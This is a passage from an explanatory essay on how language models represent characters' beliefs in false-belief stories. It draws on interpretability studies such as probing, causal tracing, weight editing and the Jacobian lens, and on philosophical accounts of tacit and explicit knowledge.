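It is less clear whether the attribution ever becomes explicit inside the model. The event log program writes down "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" before it answers, but Llama may go from its records to "the second drink" and then to "coffee" without forming a state that represents "Bob believes the cup contains coffee". The attribution does become explicit in the text, because the question contains "Bob", "believe" and "the cup", and the model adds "coffee". The model can read it there if the conversation continues.

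The prompt states part of the rule connecting seeing with believing. According to the prompt, a character forms a belief *only* by acting or observing, which implies that Bob has no belief about the cup if he couldn't see Carla. It doesn't strictly imply that he has one if he could see her, so the model has to supply that half of the rule itself. The model also has to apply the rule, and the process that does so is embodied in the weights. The stories about painted cups that Steele and colleagues used don't state the rule at all, so there the models had to supply all of it.

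### Is the record already a belief?

One could object that the record at the drink word already represents the character's belief. The prompt includes an instruction to track beliefs, and the model uses the record to answer questions about them. The record "Carla, cup, coffee" may therefore mean that Carla believes the cup contains coffee.

In CausalToM, the sentence about whether Bob can see Carla comes after the word "coffee". The activations at "coffee" are therefore the same whether or not he can see her, so they can't represent whether he believes the cup contains coffee. If the model stores that belief before the question is asked, it must do so at the sentences about who can see whom or later.

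The objection is harder to answer for Carla's own belief. Carla filled the cup, so she knows what is in it. In these stories, every character believes exactly what a record of her own actions would suggest, unless she can see someone else, so no experiment using these stories can distinguish "Carla filled the cup with coffee" from "Carla believes the cup contains coffee". A better story could separate the two by having Carla fill the cup from a jug that is labelled "coffee" but contains tea. We could then test whether the model binds Carla and the cup to coffee, to tea or to both, and which record it uses for each question.

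The results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the record may be neither. Models bind Ann to pie in much the same way when the text says that Ann loves pie, which is not a belief attribution. The ordering IDs show which things go together, but not whether the relation is loving, filling or believing. Other activations at the same word may carry that information, but the value slot that Steele and colleagues found served questions about both belief and reality. The most natural conclusion is that the record means something like "Carla, cup, coffee", and that the question determines whether the model uses it to say what she did or what she thinks.

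Existing tests rarely separate reasoning about beliefs from keeping track of events. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separates them by using a formal planning language to supply a verified record of what happened in each story. With that record fixed, reasoning about beliefs was much less difficult than earlier results had suggested. Much of what these benchmarks measure may therefore be how well a model keeps track of events.

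A text can also state a character's belief directly instead of describing an event that leads to it. Steele and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that a character believed an object was one colour, then described someone painting it another colour. If the character saw this, the model gave the new colour 91 percent of the time. If she didn't, it gave the stated colour 84 percent of the time. When the text restated her belief after she saw the painting, the model always gave the stated colour. A simple event log couldn't do this, because it has no place for statements about beliefs. The model would need either a log that includes such statements or a row for her belief that it updates as it reads, and both would give the same answers.

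### Does a model update as it reads?

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these two possibilities for facts about the world. Its test texts list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being put in, removed or moved, and end with a question about what one box contains. A model could keep a running record of all the boxes as it reads, or gather only the information it needs once the question appears.

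Linear probes applied at the last word of the question could detect fairly well whether an object was in the box the question was about. In CodeLlama-13B, they were right almost 90 percent of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was 50 percent. But probes that had to identify which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30 percent of the time, where chance was about 12 percent. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts when it reaches the question.

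Probing only the last word could miss a complete record, because a model that had kept one up to that point might copy only the contents of the box it needed to that word. Tang and colleagues also probed the full stop before the question, which worked no better, and the phrases describing each change, where they couldn't recover the affected boxes' updated contents. These checks make a running record less likely, although the model could still hold one in a form that a linear probe can't read.

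The models' mistakes are further evidence against a running record. Tang and colleagues found that when a text says to remove an object, the model marks the object itself as removed, whichever box the text names. Suppose a hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, which has no hat. A system with a running record would leave Box 3 unchanged. CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3 in 84 percent of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 percent. Erasing the mark brought the hat back in 66 percent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 percent of Llama's. When an object was removed and then put somewhere else, Llama made this kind of error in only 1 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for CodeLlama.

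A similar pattern appears in conversations where someone changes a detail of a request, such as the day of a booking. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined 304 such changes in eight models. A readout could recover the old value where it was first mentioned with 87 to 90 percent accuracy, and the new value at its own mention with 89 to 94 percent. But at the point where the model had to act, a readout could barely tell which value was current. Its accuracy was 48 to 58 percent, where guessing would give 50. A transformer can't change its activations at an earlier word, so the old value remains there. To update a record, the model has to write a new one later in the text, and this readout didn't detect one. The new record may exist in a format the readout couldn't detect, because larger models made better choices.

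Transformers can keep a running state in other circumstances. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studied sequences produced by a random process with hidden states. Its "belief state" is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states after reading the sequence so far, not a representation of another agent's beliefs. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the residual stream, but probes trained on shuffled probabilities did not.

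This difference may come from what the model needs to predict the next token. In the random sequences, the hidden state affects every token. In a story about boxes, the contents of Box 3 may not matter until somebody asks about them. Sally's belief could be somewhere in between. If the story continues with "Sally came back and walked over to the", the model needs her belief to predict the next word, even though nobody has asked about it. So a model might work out beliefs earlier in ordinary fiction than in the question-and-answer format researchers usually use.

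### Beliefs about beliefs

Working out beliefs only when asked also saves storage when questions can ask what one person thinks another person thinks. With four characters, there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 questions of the form "Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the cake is?", even if nobody appears twice in a row. A system that stored all the answers in advance would need 108 entries for these questions about a single cake.

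In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores a much shorter record. A language model reads the story once and lists each event, who had access to it, who knew about that access, and whose own belief it changed. An ordinary program then answers each question by finding the latest event that supports the relevant belief. For a question about Amy's own belief, this is the latest event that changed it. For a question about what Amy thinks Ben believes, the program searches again for the latest event that Amy thinks Ben had access to.

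The searches can lead to different events, and You et al. count how many distinct events a question requires. Many supposedly difficult questions need only one or two, because everyone saw the same thing. On questions that needed a separate event for every step, four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were asked to answer directly. They averaged 73.5 percent for one person's belief and 20 percent for four nested beliefs. On the questions in this group that used written stories, the system with the explicit record averaged 76.6 percent across all levels of nesting, compared with about 55 percent for the best prompting methods.

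These scores alone don't show how the models process the stories. But You et al. also used interventions to study some of the wrong answers, and linked them to evidence for a shallower belief, such as what Amy thinks instead of what Amy thinks Ben thinks. We would expect this kind of mistake from a model that searches its records when asked and retrieves the wrong one.

### How to tell storing from deriving

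A more direct test could extend the story about Bob and Carla. In the longer version, Carla fills a cup with coffee and a jug with milk. The next sentence says that Bob can see her, the one after that is about the weather, and the question comes last.

If the model works out Bob's beliefs as it reads, some activations at the sentence about Bob or the sentence about the weather should encode that he thinks the cup contains coffee. Replacing those activations should change the model's answers about what Bob thinks is in the cup, and related answers such as whether he would be surprised to find coffee there. It should not change the answers about what Bob believes about the jug or what Carla believes about either container. If the model has stored only that Bob can see Carla, an investigator could add or remove Bob's knowledge of both containers together, but could change his belief about the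 cup alone only by altering the stored information about what Carla did.

Blocking the question's attention to the sentences about Carla would be a useful second test. If the model still answered "coffee", it would have to be using something it had computed later in the story. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have stored "Bob believes the cup contains the first drink" and still need to go back to the word "coffee" to identify that drink.

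It would also help to run both tests with the question placed before the story. The model can then work out Bob's belief about the cup as soon as it reads that he saw Carla. Given the same story, the same model might store the belief when the question comes first and derive it at the end when the question comes last.

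## What can the weights hold about other people's beliefs?

Llama's records about Bob and Carla are in its activations and concern only that story. But in story after story, the model infers what a character believes from what that character saw, and whatever lets it do so must be in the weights.

Weights could hold three kinds of information that help a model answer questions about beliefs. The first is memorised facts about particular people, such as that Ptolemy believed the sun goes round the earth. The second is a general rule, such as "whoever did not see the change still believes the old state". The third is associations that produce right answers to questions about familiar stories. The Sally story has appeared in print so often that a model might learn to follow it with "basket" as it learns the next line of a nursery rhyme.

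Only the memorised facts and the general rule could count as knowledge about beliefs, because a link between a well-known text and the word "basket" is only about that text. We may not be able to tell from a model's answers which of these it relies on. Philosophers had the same problem decades ago in a dispute about grammar.

### Which rule does a system follow?

Noam Chomsky proposed in the 1960s that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language, although most can't state its rules. W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour. If a speaker hasn't explicitly represented any of them, it is unclear what makes it true that she follows one set rather than another.

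The philosopher Gareth Evans discussed a small language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. We could describe what a speaker knows with 100 rules, one for the meaning of each sentence, or with twenty rules, one for each word, plus a rule for combining them. Both descriptions fit everything she says. But suppose she forgets what one of the names means. If she relied on a rule for each word, she should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain the name. If she had learned each sentence separately, there is no reason why losing one should affect the other nine.

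Martin Davies developed this idea into an account of tacit knowledge, which Budding (2025) applies to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* Tacit knowledge of a rule, in Davies's sense, doesn't require the rule to be written down, but it does require more than behaving as if one followed it. Budding's example of mere conformity is a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers might fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about slit and round pupils equally well.

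Davies set three conditions. Budding explains them with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The first condition, *semantic description*, requires the network's inputs and outputs to mean something. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" both concern where the tower is, so they share a pattern of meaning.

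The main condition is *causal systematicity*, which requires inputs that share a pattern of meaning to go through one common mechanism. For example, a single component should help produce the answer to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. A network that memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition, even if all its answers were right.

The remaining condition, *syntactic structure*, requires those inputs to share a property that causes the common mechanism to process them. Davies used "syntactic" to describe the physical properties of an input that determine its effects, not its grammar.

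This gives an answer to Quine, because intervening can distinguish two networks that otherwise behave identically. If a network has a common mechanism for the Eiffel Tower, changing that mechanism should change its answers to every question about where the tower is, whereas if it memorised the sentences one by one, changing one should leave the others unchanged.

However, the test shows only which cases a network groups together, not what the grouping means. Suppose one mechanism handles every story in which someone misses a change. The network might be following the rule "she believes what she last saw" or the rule "answer with what she last saw", which doesn't involve belief. To distinguish these rules, we need cases where they give different answers, such as the one in which Anne telephones Sally.

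Davies's account is also stricter than Dennett's examples of tacit representation, because it requires a particular internal organisation. Cummins could accept that a network has this organisation and still hold that it executes the rule without representing it.

### Can a distributed network meet the conditions?

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations could not have tacit knowledge, because they fail the condition of syntactic structure. He relied on Paul Smolensky's point that a symbolic program uses the same symbol for coffee every time, but a network may represent coffee with slightly different patterns of activation in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no pattern in common, they may not all engage the same mechanism.

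Budding replies that the condition is too strict. She proposes that a network need only map inputs with similar meanings to nearby points in its vector space, so that it can recognise them as similar and process them in the same way. She argues that transformers do this through their *embedding layer*, which turns each word into a vector and gives words with similar meanings similar vectors.

The belief rule depends on whether Sally saw the change, and similar sentences can differ on this. "Sally saw Anne move the marble" and "Sally never saw Anne move the marble" differ by one word, but the model has to treat them in opposite ways. It should treat "Sally slept through it all" like the second sentence, although the two share only the word "Sally". The embedding layer can't make this connection because it looks up the same vector for a token wherever the token appears. Later layers have to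 represent both sleeping and leaving the room as ways of missing a change.

There is another way to answer Davies, using the linear readouts described earlier. Suppose that after some layers, two sentences about missing a change produce the vectors

x₁ = u + n₁ and x₂ = u + n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ contain everything that differs between the two contexts. If a later component reads along a direction w that is perpendicular to both n₁ and n₂ but not to u, it gets the same number from each:

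w · x₁ = w · x₂ = w · u.

The two patterns differ overall, but they share a property exactly, and that property can determine what happens next. This exact match comes closer to Davies's original condition than nearness does, if we count the state at that layer as the input to the common mechanism. It shows only that a distributed network could meet the condition, and we would still have to find such a direction in a real model.

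### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence that a real model has common mechanisms comes from 2022 experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on early models including GPT-J. To find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they corrupted its activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one part at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The results of this method, called *causal tracing*, suggested that the model stores such facts in MLPs in the middle layers.

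Meng and colleagues suggested that these MLPs work like a lookup table. A vector k that represents the Eiffel Tower goes in, and a vector v that carries facts about it comes out. If W is the matrix that turns one into the other, then Wk is approximately v. To move the tower to Rome, they computed a vector v* that would make the model answer "Rome" and replaced W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) aᵀ / (aᵀk).

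Here a = C⁻¹k, where the matrix C describes how input vectors vary across a large sample of text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For any other input j, the output changes in proportion to aᵀj, which is close to zero if j has little in common with k. The edit should therefore change answers to questions about the Eiffel Tower and leave most other facts unchanged.

The results largely matched this prediction. Edited models usually gave the new answer to paraphrases of the original sentence and kept their old answers about other things. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin describes passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. She concludes that the edited MLP acts as a kind of common mechanism, so at least some language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. She calls the evidence preliminary, partly because some edits did not carry over to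 paraphrases and others affected unrelated facts.

The paraphrases all named the same subject, as well as sharing a meaning. The name "Eiffel Tower" produces a similar vector k in each sentence, so the network can easily handle them all the same way. The belief rule has to cover stories that may have no telltale word in common, so success with the Eiffel Tower is weak evidence that a model has a common mechanism for changes that a character missed.

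Later studies found that editing a fact in a model often doesn't change the other facts that follow from it. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also move it to Italy. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested thousands of edits for such consequences and found that the main editing methods often missed them. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead worked better. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues asked edited models questions that used the new fact as one step. After changing who the British prime minister was, for instance, they asked who the prime minister was married to. The models could repeat the new fact but did very badly on these questions.

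It is also unclear where the model stores facts. Budding reports that when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments, edits in other locations worked about as well as edits in the one causal tracing had picked out. She takes this to mean that causal tracing may not reliably find the common mechanism, which might be spread over several layers. An edit might also override the old fact without replacing it. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, a strong signal for "Rome" from one layer could outweigh a signal for "Paris" from another. The edit would then show where an investigator can control the answer, but not necessarily where the model had stored the fact.

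### Can a model reason from the facts in its weights?

Cummins held that a system knows something only if it can use it as a premise in reasoning. Facts in a model's weights can fail this requirement in simple ways.

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Given the name, the models could complete the sentence, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Berglund and colleagues called this the *reversal curse*. GPT-4 had a similar problem with a large set of real celebrities. It answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the celebrity child, it was right only 33 percent of the time.

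A model can usually reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so the difficulty of reversing a learned fact comes from how the weights store it. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but not necessarily A more likely after B. So a model might state what Ptolemy believed about the sun but fail to name him when asked who held that belief.

Another test is whether a model can combine two facts. To answer "Where did the author of the *Almagest* think the earth was?", it must identify the author as Ptolemy and then recall what Ptolemy thought. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts that appeared in separate documents. When the models had to answer at once, they did no better than chance on questions that required both facts. They could combine the facts if they wrote out the first step before answering. They could also answer at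 once if one of the facts was a real one they had learned in their original training.

The order of a transformer's layers may explain some of these failures. If a model identifies Ptolemy only at layer 50, and the layers that store his beliefs come earlier, the model can't look them up in the same pass. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which corrected many of the model's wrong answers.

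Both failures are only partial in more recent models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60 percent of his two-step questions and about a third of his three-step questions without writing out any intermediate steps.

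Reversals have also become easier to teach. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models still often failed to reverse statements they had learned in training, but could reverse them when the statements were in the prompt. Adding inferences from those statements to the training data helped a lot. A reasoning model can also work through a two-step question by writing down the intermediate answer, such as "the author was Ptolemy", and reading it back.

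Whether a fact in the weights can serve as a premise therefore depends on the question and on how the model learned it. A model's memorised facts about Ptolemy may meet Cummins's requirement in only one direction.

### Changing a tiny fraction of the weights

In a study published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, Yuheng Wu and colleagues looked for weights that matter for theory of mind in general. Petrova (2025) describes their method in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*. They measured how much a small change in each weight affected a model's performance on false-belief tasks. They then did the same for ordinary language modelling and excluded the weights that mattered for it. The remaining weights were supposed to be specific to theory of mind.

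Altering these weights substantially lowered several models' scores on theory-of-mind questions, even though the weights made up as little as 0.001 percent of the total, or 70,000 in a model with 7 billion. Altering the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

The same change to those 70,000 weights also made the models worse at finding where a piece of information is in a longer text, so the weights may not specifically contain the model's knowledge of other minds. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to *rotary position embedding*, a method that many transformers use to encode word order. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the word's position, and different parts of the vector rotate at different speeds. The sensitive weights corresponded to the rotation speeds that the models relied on most. Wu and colleagues didn't find the same pattern in a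 model that encodes position differently.

The change also scattered the models' attention to irrelevant tokens such as punctuation marks. Many models direct a lot of attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is, and this seems to keep the rest of their attention stable. After the change, the models were worse at understanding text in general.

This explains the models' failures on false-belief tasks without assuming that the altered weights hold anything about belief. To answer a question about Sally, a model must identify where the marble was when she left, and it can't do that if it can no longer track word order.

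Subtracting the weights that matter for ordinary language modelling doesn't solve this problem. A model can predict most words in ordinary text from the last few words, whereas a false-belief story depends on exact details from several sentences back, so weights that are important for finding such details could survive the subtraction. The comparison with random weights shows only that models can tolerate most small changes. It would be more informative to test the altered models on stories that are just as hard to follow but don't involve beliefs, such as Bloom and German's example of an outdated photograph. If the models failed those equally often, the weights would be necessary for theory of mind only because they are needed to follow such detailed stories.

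Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, gave a similar reading in a release from Stevens Institute of Technology, suggesting that models use "built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words" to make social inferences. The study is therefore evidence about what the inferences depend on, but not about whether the models have a rule about belief.

A mechanism for understanding other minds might also be used for other tasks. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of language models that support theory of mind. They present evidence that theory of mind is integrated with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. If they are right, damage to a genuine theory-of-mind mechanism should also affect pragmatic reasoning. Harm to other tasks therefore doesn't by itself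 show that a mechanism is unrelated to beliefs. It matters whether those tasks also depend on mental states.

### Knowledge without a feature

If a model has a rule about belief, researchers might expect to find a *feature* for it, meaning a direction in the model's activations that stands for something. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that there may be no such feature. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions but doubted that they represent everything they know this way, and he used Dennett's idea of tacit representation to explain why.

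A network that moves knights correctly in chess might have a feature for the rule, but by the regress that Carroll described, some circuit must eventually apply a rule without using a further feature. Smith suggests that circuits might do this from the start, so the network could move knights correctly without any feature that means "knights move like this". Where features do appear, they may be by-products of the circuits that apply the rule.

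His other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it chooses one move over another because its search found that the chosen move leads to better positions many turns later. The program represents its decision explicitly, and we can read some of its judgements about positions from the network. But there may be no state that represents why the chosen move is better, because the reason is spread over the whole search.

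A model's weights could hold a rule about belief, such as "people who miss a change keep their old beliefs", that nothing in its activations represents. The activations might explicitly represent both the fact that Sally was out of the room and the answer "basket", with a circuit that produces the answer from the fact. The visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues proposed would be a circuit of this kind, if it works as they suggest.

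Smith's argument shows that this is possible, but not that it happens. Smith later thought the argument had held up well and that he should have been more confident in it. He had come to think that the regress probably always refuted the idea that a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, because we would still have to explain how the model understands the feature.

It is hard to test whether a network can know something that none of its features represents. If researchers search for a feature and don't find one, they may have looked in the wrong layer, or the feature may stand for something people have no word for. Smith agrees that good experiments are difficult to design, but he thinks researchers could find a clear counterexample, which would be a structure that obviously does some job in the network and that they can't describe in terms of single directions. Some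 models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. This counts against the idea that every feature is a single direction, but the circle still represents the days explicitly, so it isn't an example of tacit knowledge.

### One change, many stories

Davies's test is useful here because it requires a mechanism that the network uses for many stories and a way to change that mechanism, but doesn't require finding a feature for the rule.

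Suppose we choose ten ways of missing a change, such as leaving the room, falling asleep or looking the other way. We also choose ten things that can change, such as where a marble is, what a bottle contains or what colour a cup is. Combining them gives 100 kinds of story. A model that gets all of them right could be organised in several ways:

| What the weights hold | Number of mechanisms | Kinds of story affected by changing one |
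|---|---|---|
| An association for each kind of story | 100 | 1 |
| A rule for each way of missing a change | 10 | 10 |
| One general rule | 1 | 100 |

The change should be to the weights, because replacing activations in one story could alter the model's information about that story without changing the rule. Suppose we edit the weights so that the model treats people as learning of a change even if they missed it. The model should then answer "box" when asked where Sally will look, and give the true contents of the bottle when asked what someone who slept through the switch thinks is in it. It should also stop predicting that either of them will be surprised.

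The edit should leave other answers unchanged. The model should still answer correctly when a character saw the change, and when asked where the marble is, where it started, and whether Sally was out of the room. If it now places Sally in the room, the edit has damaged its record of events rather than the rule. If it starts giving many kinds of wrong answers, the edit has probably broken something more basic, as in the study of sparse weights.

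Outdated photographs would be a useful further test. If the edited model also expects an old photograph to show the new scene, the mechanism probably applies to anything that records a scene and can go out of date, rather than to beliefs specifically.

A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. Networks often contain several components that do the same job, so if changing one mechanism has little effect, a second copy of the general rule may have taken over. An investigator would have to look for other copies and change them all together before concluding that the model has a separate rule for each kind of story.

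Some existing results bear on this, though they come from changing activations rather than weights. Steele and colleagues found that one set of directions determined whether a model answered with a character's belief or with reality, across different objects and colours. That looks like a common mechanism for choosing whose view to report, but not for working out what someone who missed a change believes. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the visibility lookback in two sets of stories, which makes it a natural place to try the edit. However, the directions that carried the ordering IDs differed between the two sets, and the mechanism that links seeing to believing may differ too. If an edit there changed the answers in one set but not the other, the model would have at least two narrower rules that happen to work in the same way.

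## Must a model be able to state a belief for it to be explicit?

On Dennett's and Kirsh's accounts, a system can represent something explicitly even if it can't report it. Psychologists, by contrast, often call knowledge explicit if a person can report it, and implicit if it affects what she does but she can't put it into words. When they say young children have an "implicit theory of mind", they mean that a child's behaviour reflects another person's belief even though the child answers a question about that belief incorrectly.

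### Children who look in the right place

In 1994, Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told a story about a mouse called Sam to children aged roughly two and a half to four and a half. Sam leaves his cheese in one of two boxes, each in front of a different mouse hole, and goes to bed. Another mouse then moves the cheese to the other box. When Sam wakes up hungry, the experimenter wonders aloud where he will look, and a camera records which hole the child watches. The experimenter then asks the child directly where Sam will look.

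Children up to two years and ten months old showed no sign of expecting Sam at the hole where he had left his cheese. Of those aged two years and eleven months or older, about 90 percent watched that hole, but only 45 percent answered the question correctly.

Ted Ruffman and colleagues found a similar gap in 2001 and also asked children to bet counters on where the character would appear. Children who looked at the right place but gave the wrong answer tended to bet heavily on that answer. They seem to have been unaware of whatever was guiding their eyes, rather than just unsure which answer to give.

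Other researchers looked for the same ability in infants. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for a toy in its actual location, although she hadn't seen it move there. Looking longer is a common sign of surprise. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first at the window that a person with a false belief would reach through.

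Later attempts to repeat this kind of result have often failed. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four influential tests of anticipatory looking in a preregistered study. Only one gave the original result, and it no longer did once they removed a flaw in its design. In 2021, two laboratories repeated Southgate's experiment and didn't get her result, although she and another of the original researchers were on the team. The evidence that infants track false beliefs is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2007. The evidence for the gap in three-year-olds is somewhat stronger.

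Suppose that a three-year-old looks at Sally's basket and then answers "box". We can't tell from her gaze whether she represents Sally's belief. The child's brain might contain an active state that means "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", which the system that directs her eyes can read but the system that produces her answers can't. A psychologist would then call her knowledge implicit, but it would be explicit on Dennett's definition. Or she might have a built-in habit of looking where people last saw things, in which case she might have no state that represents Sally's belief.

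A system may also be able to report a belief that none of its current states represents. The event log program can report Sally's belief whenever someone asks, but it has no state that represents her belief until then.

### Which part of the knowledge is explicit?

In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) try to explain why psychologists connect explicit knowledge with report and consciousness. They begin with an example from ordinary speech: if you tell someone that a man is a bachelor, you convey explicitly that he is a bachelor and implicitly that he is unmarried. Similarly, they count a fact as explicit in a mind if some internal state has the function of indicating exactly that fact. Other facts that must hold for the person to know it can remain implicit.

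A single piece of knowledge has several parts, and a person can represent some of them explicitly without the others:

| What becomes explicit | What the person represents |
|---|---|
| A property | "cat" |
| The individual that has it | "this is a cat" |
| The time, and that it is a fact | "it is a fact that this is now a cat" |
| The attitude | "there is knowledge that this is now a cat" |
| Who has the attitude | "I know that this is now a cat" |

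Dienes and Perner argue that the parts become explicit in roughly this order, with each row requiring the ones above it. They illustrate the first row with a game in which a player sees an animal and calls out "cat" or "dog". The player conveys that this particular animal is a cat, but the word "cat" refers only to the property of being a cat.

The scheme offers an explanation for a finding about words that appear too briefly for people to notice. If "butter" flashes on a screen, people are more likely to mention butter when asked to name milk products, but they can't say which word appeared. On this account, they represent "butter" without representing that a word has just appeared. They can't answer a question about the word because it refers to an event they don't represent.

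The same could be true of a child watching the Sally story. "Basket" might be active in her mind and draw her eyes to the basket without any state that connects it to Sally. If so, her knowledge lacks the connection to Sally that would make it a belief attribution, as well as a route to speech.

The last two rows concern the child's own attitude, not Sally's. A child could explicitly represent "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", including Sally's attitude, without representing "I know that Sally thinks so". For Dienes and Perner, the clearest cases of explicit knowledge include this second representation. The representationalist criterion requires only that a system represent another agent's belief, not that it also represent its own knowledge of that belief.

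Steiner makes a related distinction between representations *in* a system and representations *for* it. Conscious access, verbal report and voluntary control are ways to find out what a person explicitly knows, but they aren't enough to establish what her brain explicitly represents. In blindsight, for example, people with damage to the visual cortex can guess where an object is while denying that they see it. Steiner thinks their brains probably represent the location explicitly, although the people themselves know it only implicitly or tacitly.

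He also finds Dienes and Perner's definition of explicit representation too loose. The connection weights in a neural network arguably have the function of indicating how things in the world are related, so the definition might count everything in them as explicit.

### When a model's answer doesn't match its activations

Mistral resembles Clements and Perner's three-year-olds in some ways, because Zhu and colleagues' probes were right about characters' false beliefs far more often than Mistral's answers were. But the children's eye movements show that some part of the child uses the information, while the probes don't show that Mistral uses it. The evidence for that comes from the steering experiment.

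A model may also hold the same information in two forms and be able to report from only one of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey on how models represent the names and traits of characters in a text. Models use one form for the character currently under discussion and another for characters mentioned earlier, and they can use only the first to answer direct questions.

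### What "verbalizable" means

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the representations that Claude models can put into words. They call a representation *verbalizable* if it enables the model to say a certain word if the occasion arises, even if the model is not about to say it.

To find these representations, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer. If h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, they computed the matrix

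J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where t′ is the same position or a later one, and E takes the average over positions and a thousand texts. The model already has a matrix, W_U, that turns the final layer's vector into a score for each token. Multiplying the two gives W_U J_ℓ, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction at layer ℓ that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that token. Averaging over many texts helps to separate what the model is in a position to say from what it happens to say in one text.

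The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words, so we should expect some link between these directions and what the model reports. In a more demanding test, Gurnee and colleagues split the average activation for each concept into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so 5 percent of the time.

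The directions also affect steps that the model never states. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

### Using information without reporting it

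In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the words of the question. The model answered French when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

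The model therefore uses information about the language when it writes, but that information doesn't determine what it reports. This is close to Steiner's distinction between representations in a system and representations for it, and here an intervention separates the two. Gurnee and colleagues compare this result to blindsight.

What the model can report also depends on its task. When it continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines. If some state carries the line length while the model writes, and the part that chooses line breaks reads that state, the length is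 explicit in Dennett's sense before it is verbalizable.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the verbalizable representations to a *global workspace*, which in one theory of consciousness makes a small amount of information available to many processes in the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the findings in light of that theory. The question about Sally doesn't depend on whether Claude is conscious, because the experiments concern what a model can use and report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

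### Does any of this concern another agent's beliefs?

None of these experiments tests whether a model represents what someone else believes. In the closest one, the model described the experience of a person waiting by the phone for news she dreads. After the strongest verbalizable representations were removed from a band of layers, it still wrote about her in detail, but the result read more like a log of events than a description of what she felt. The same thing happened when the model described its own experience, which suggests that these representations help it write about experience in general.

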